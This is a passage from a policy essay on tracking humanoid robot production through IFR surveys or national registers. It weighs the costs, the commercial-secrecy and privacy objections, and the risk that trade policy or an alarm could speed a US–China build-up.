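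The IFR could improve the statistics most quickly, because robot makers already trust it with confidential data. It could ask the largest makers for quarterly totals and publish only the growth rate. Five companies dominate the humanoid market, so even a short survey would cover most of it. Companies that supply reducers could report planned capacity in the same way. The IFR has no power to act on what it finds, so labour ministries and the government institutes that test AI systems would need to agree in advance on how to respond to each level of warning.

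### The case against monitoring

The direct cost of a quarterly survey is small, since makers already count their shipments. A register of individual robots costs more. The Next Web says that makers have to submit detailed technical data for every unit, which a large company can automate but a start-up with 20 robots may find a burden. A register is probably excessive if the only purpose is to give a warning.

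Commercial secrecy is a more serious objection. In a market with five large makers, a company that knows its own shipments can often work out a rival's from the total. The IFR's four-company rule would not prevent this. It would help to publish growth without totals, or to have an auditor see the raw numbers and announce only whether they had crossed a threshold. Neither would satisfy a company that did not want its government to know its plans.

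A register also gives the state information about private property. Biometric Update's *China creates digital ID for humanoid robots* predicts that other countries will refuse any scheme that gives the Chinese government continuous access to data from their robots. Rival national registers could then differ in which machines they count and how they count them, as the market researchers' figures do now. Monthly totals would avoid most of the privacy problem, because they do not require anyone to know where a particular robot is.

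The strongest objection is that governments would use the figures for trade policy. This can easily happen, as in the American investigation, where the department that monitors the imports also advises the president on whether to restrict them. Importers who expect tariffs after April 2027 have a reason to buy early, which could look like a surge in American demand just before the talks end. Legal 500's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics And Industrial Machinery* (2026) notes that the president may also offer incentives for new investment in US robot production. Those incentives would increase factory construction whether or not robots had become more useful.

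An alarm could also speed up the expansion it warns about. If credible figures showed that China's robot production had started to double every few months, the most likely American response might be a crash programme to catch up, and China would presumably respond in the same way. Secrecy would not reliably prevent this, because intelligence agencies can count factories from satellite images, and rough estimates may frighten governments more than accurate ones. This risk is still a good reason to give the work to a body outside the trade ministries, preferably one that both countries supply with data, and to set the thresholds for an alarm while the numbers are small.
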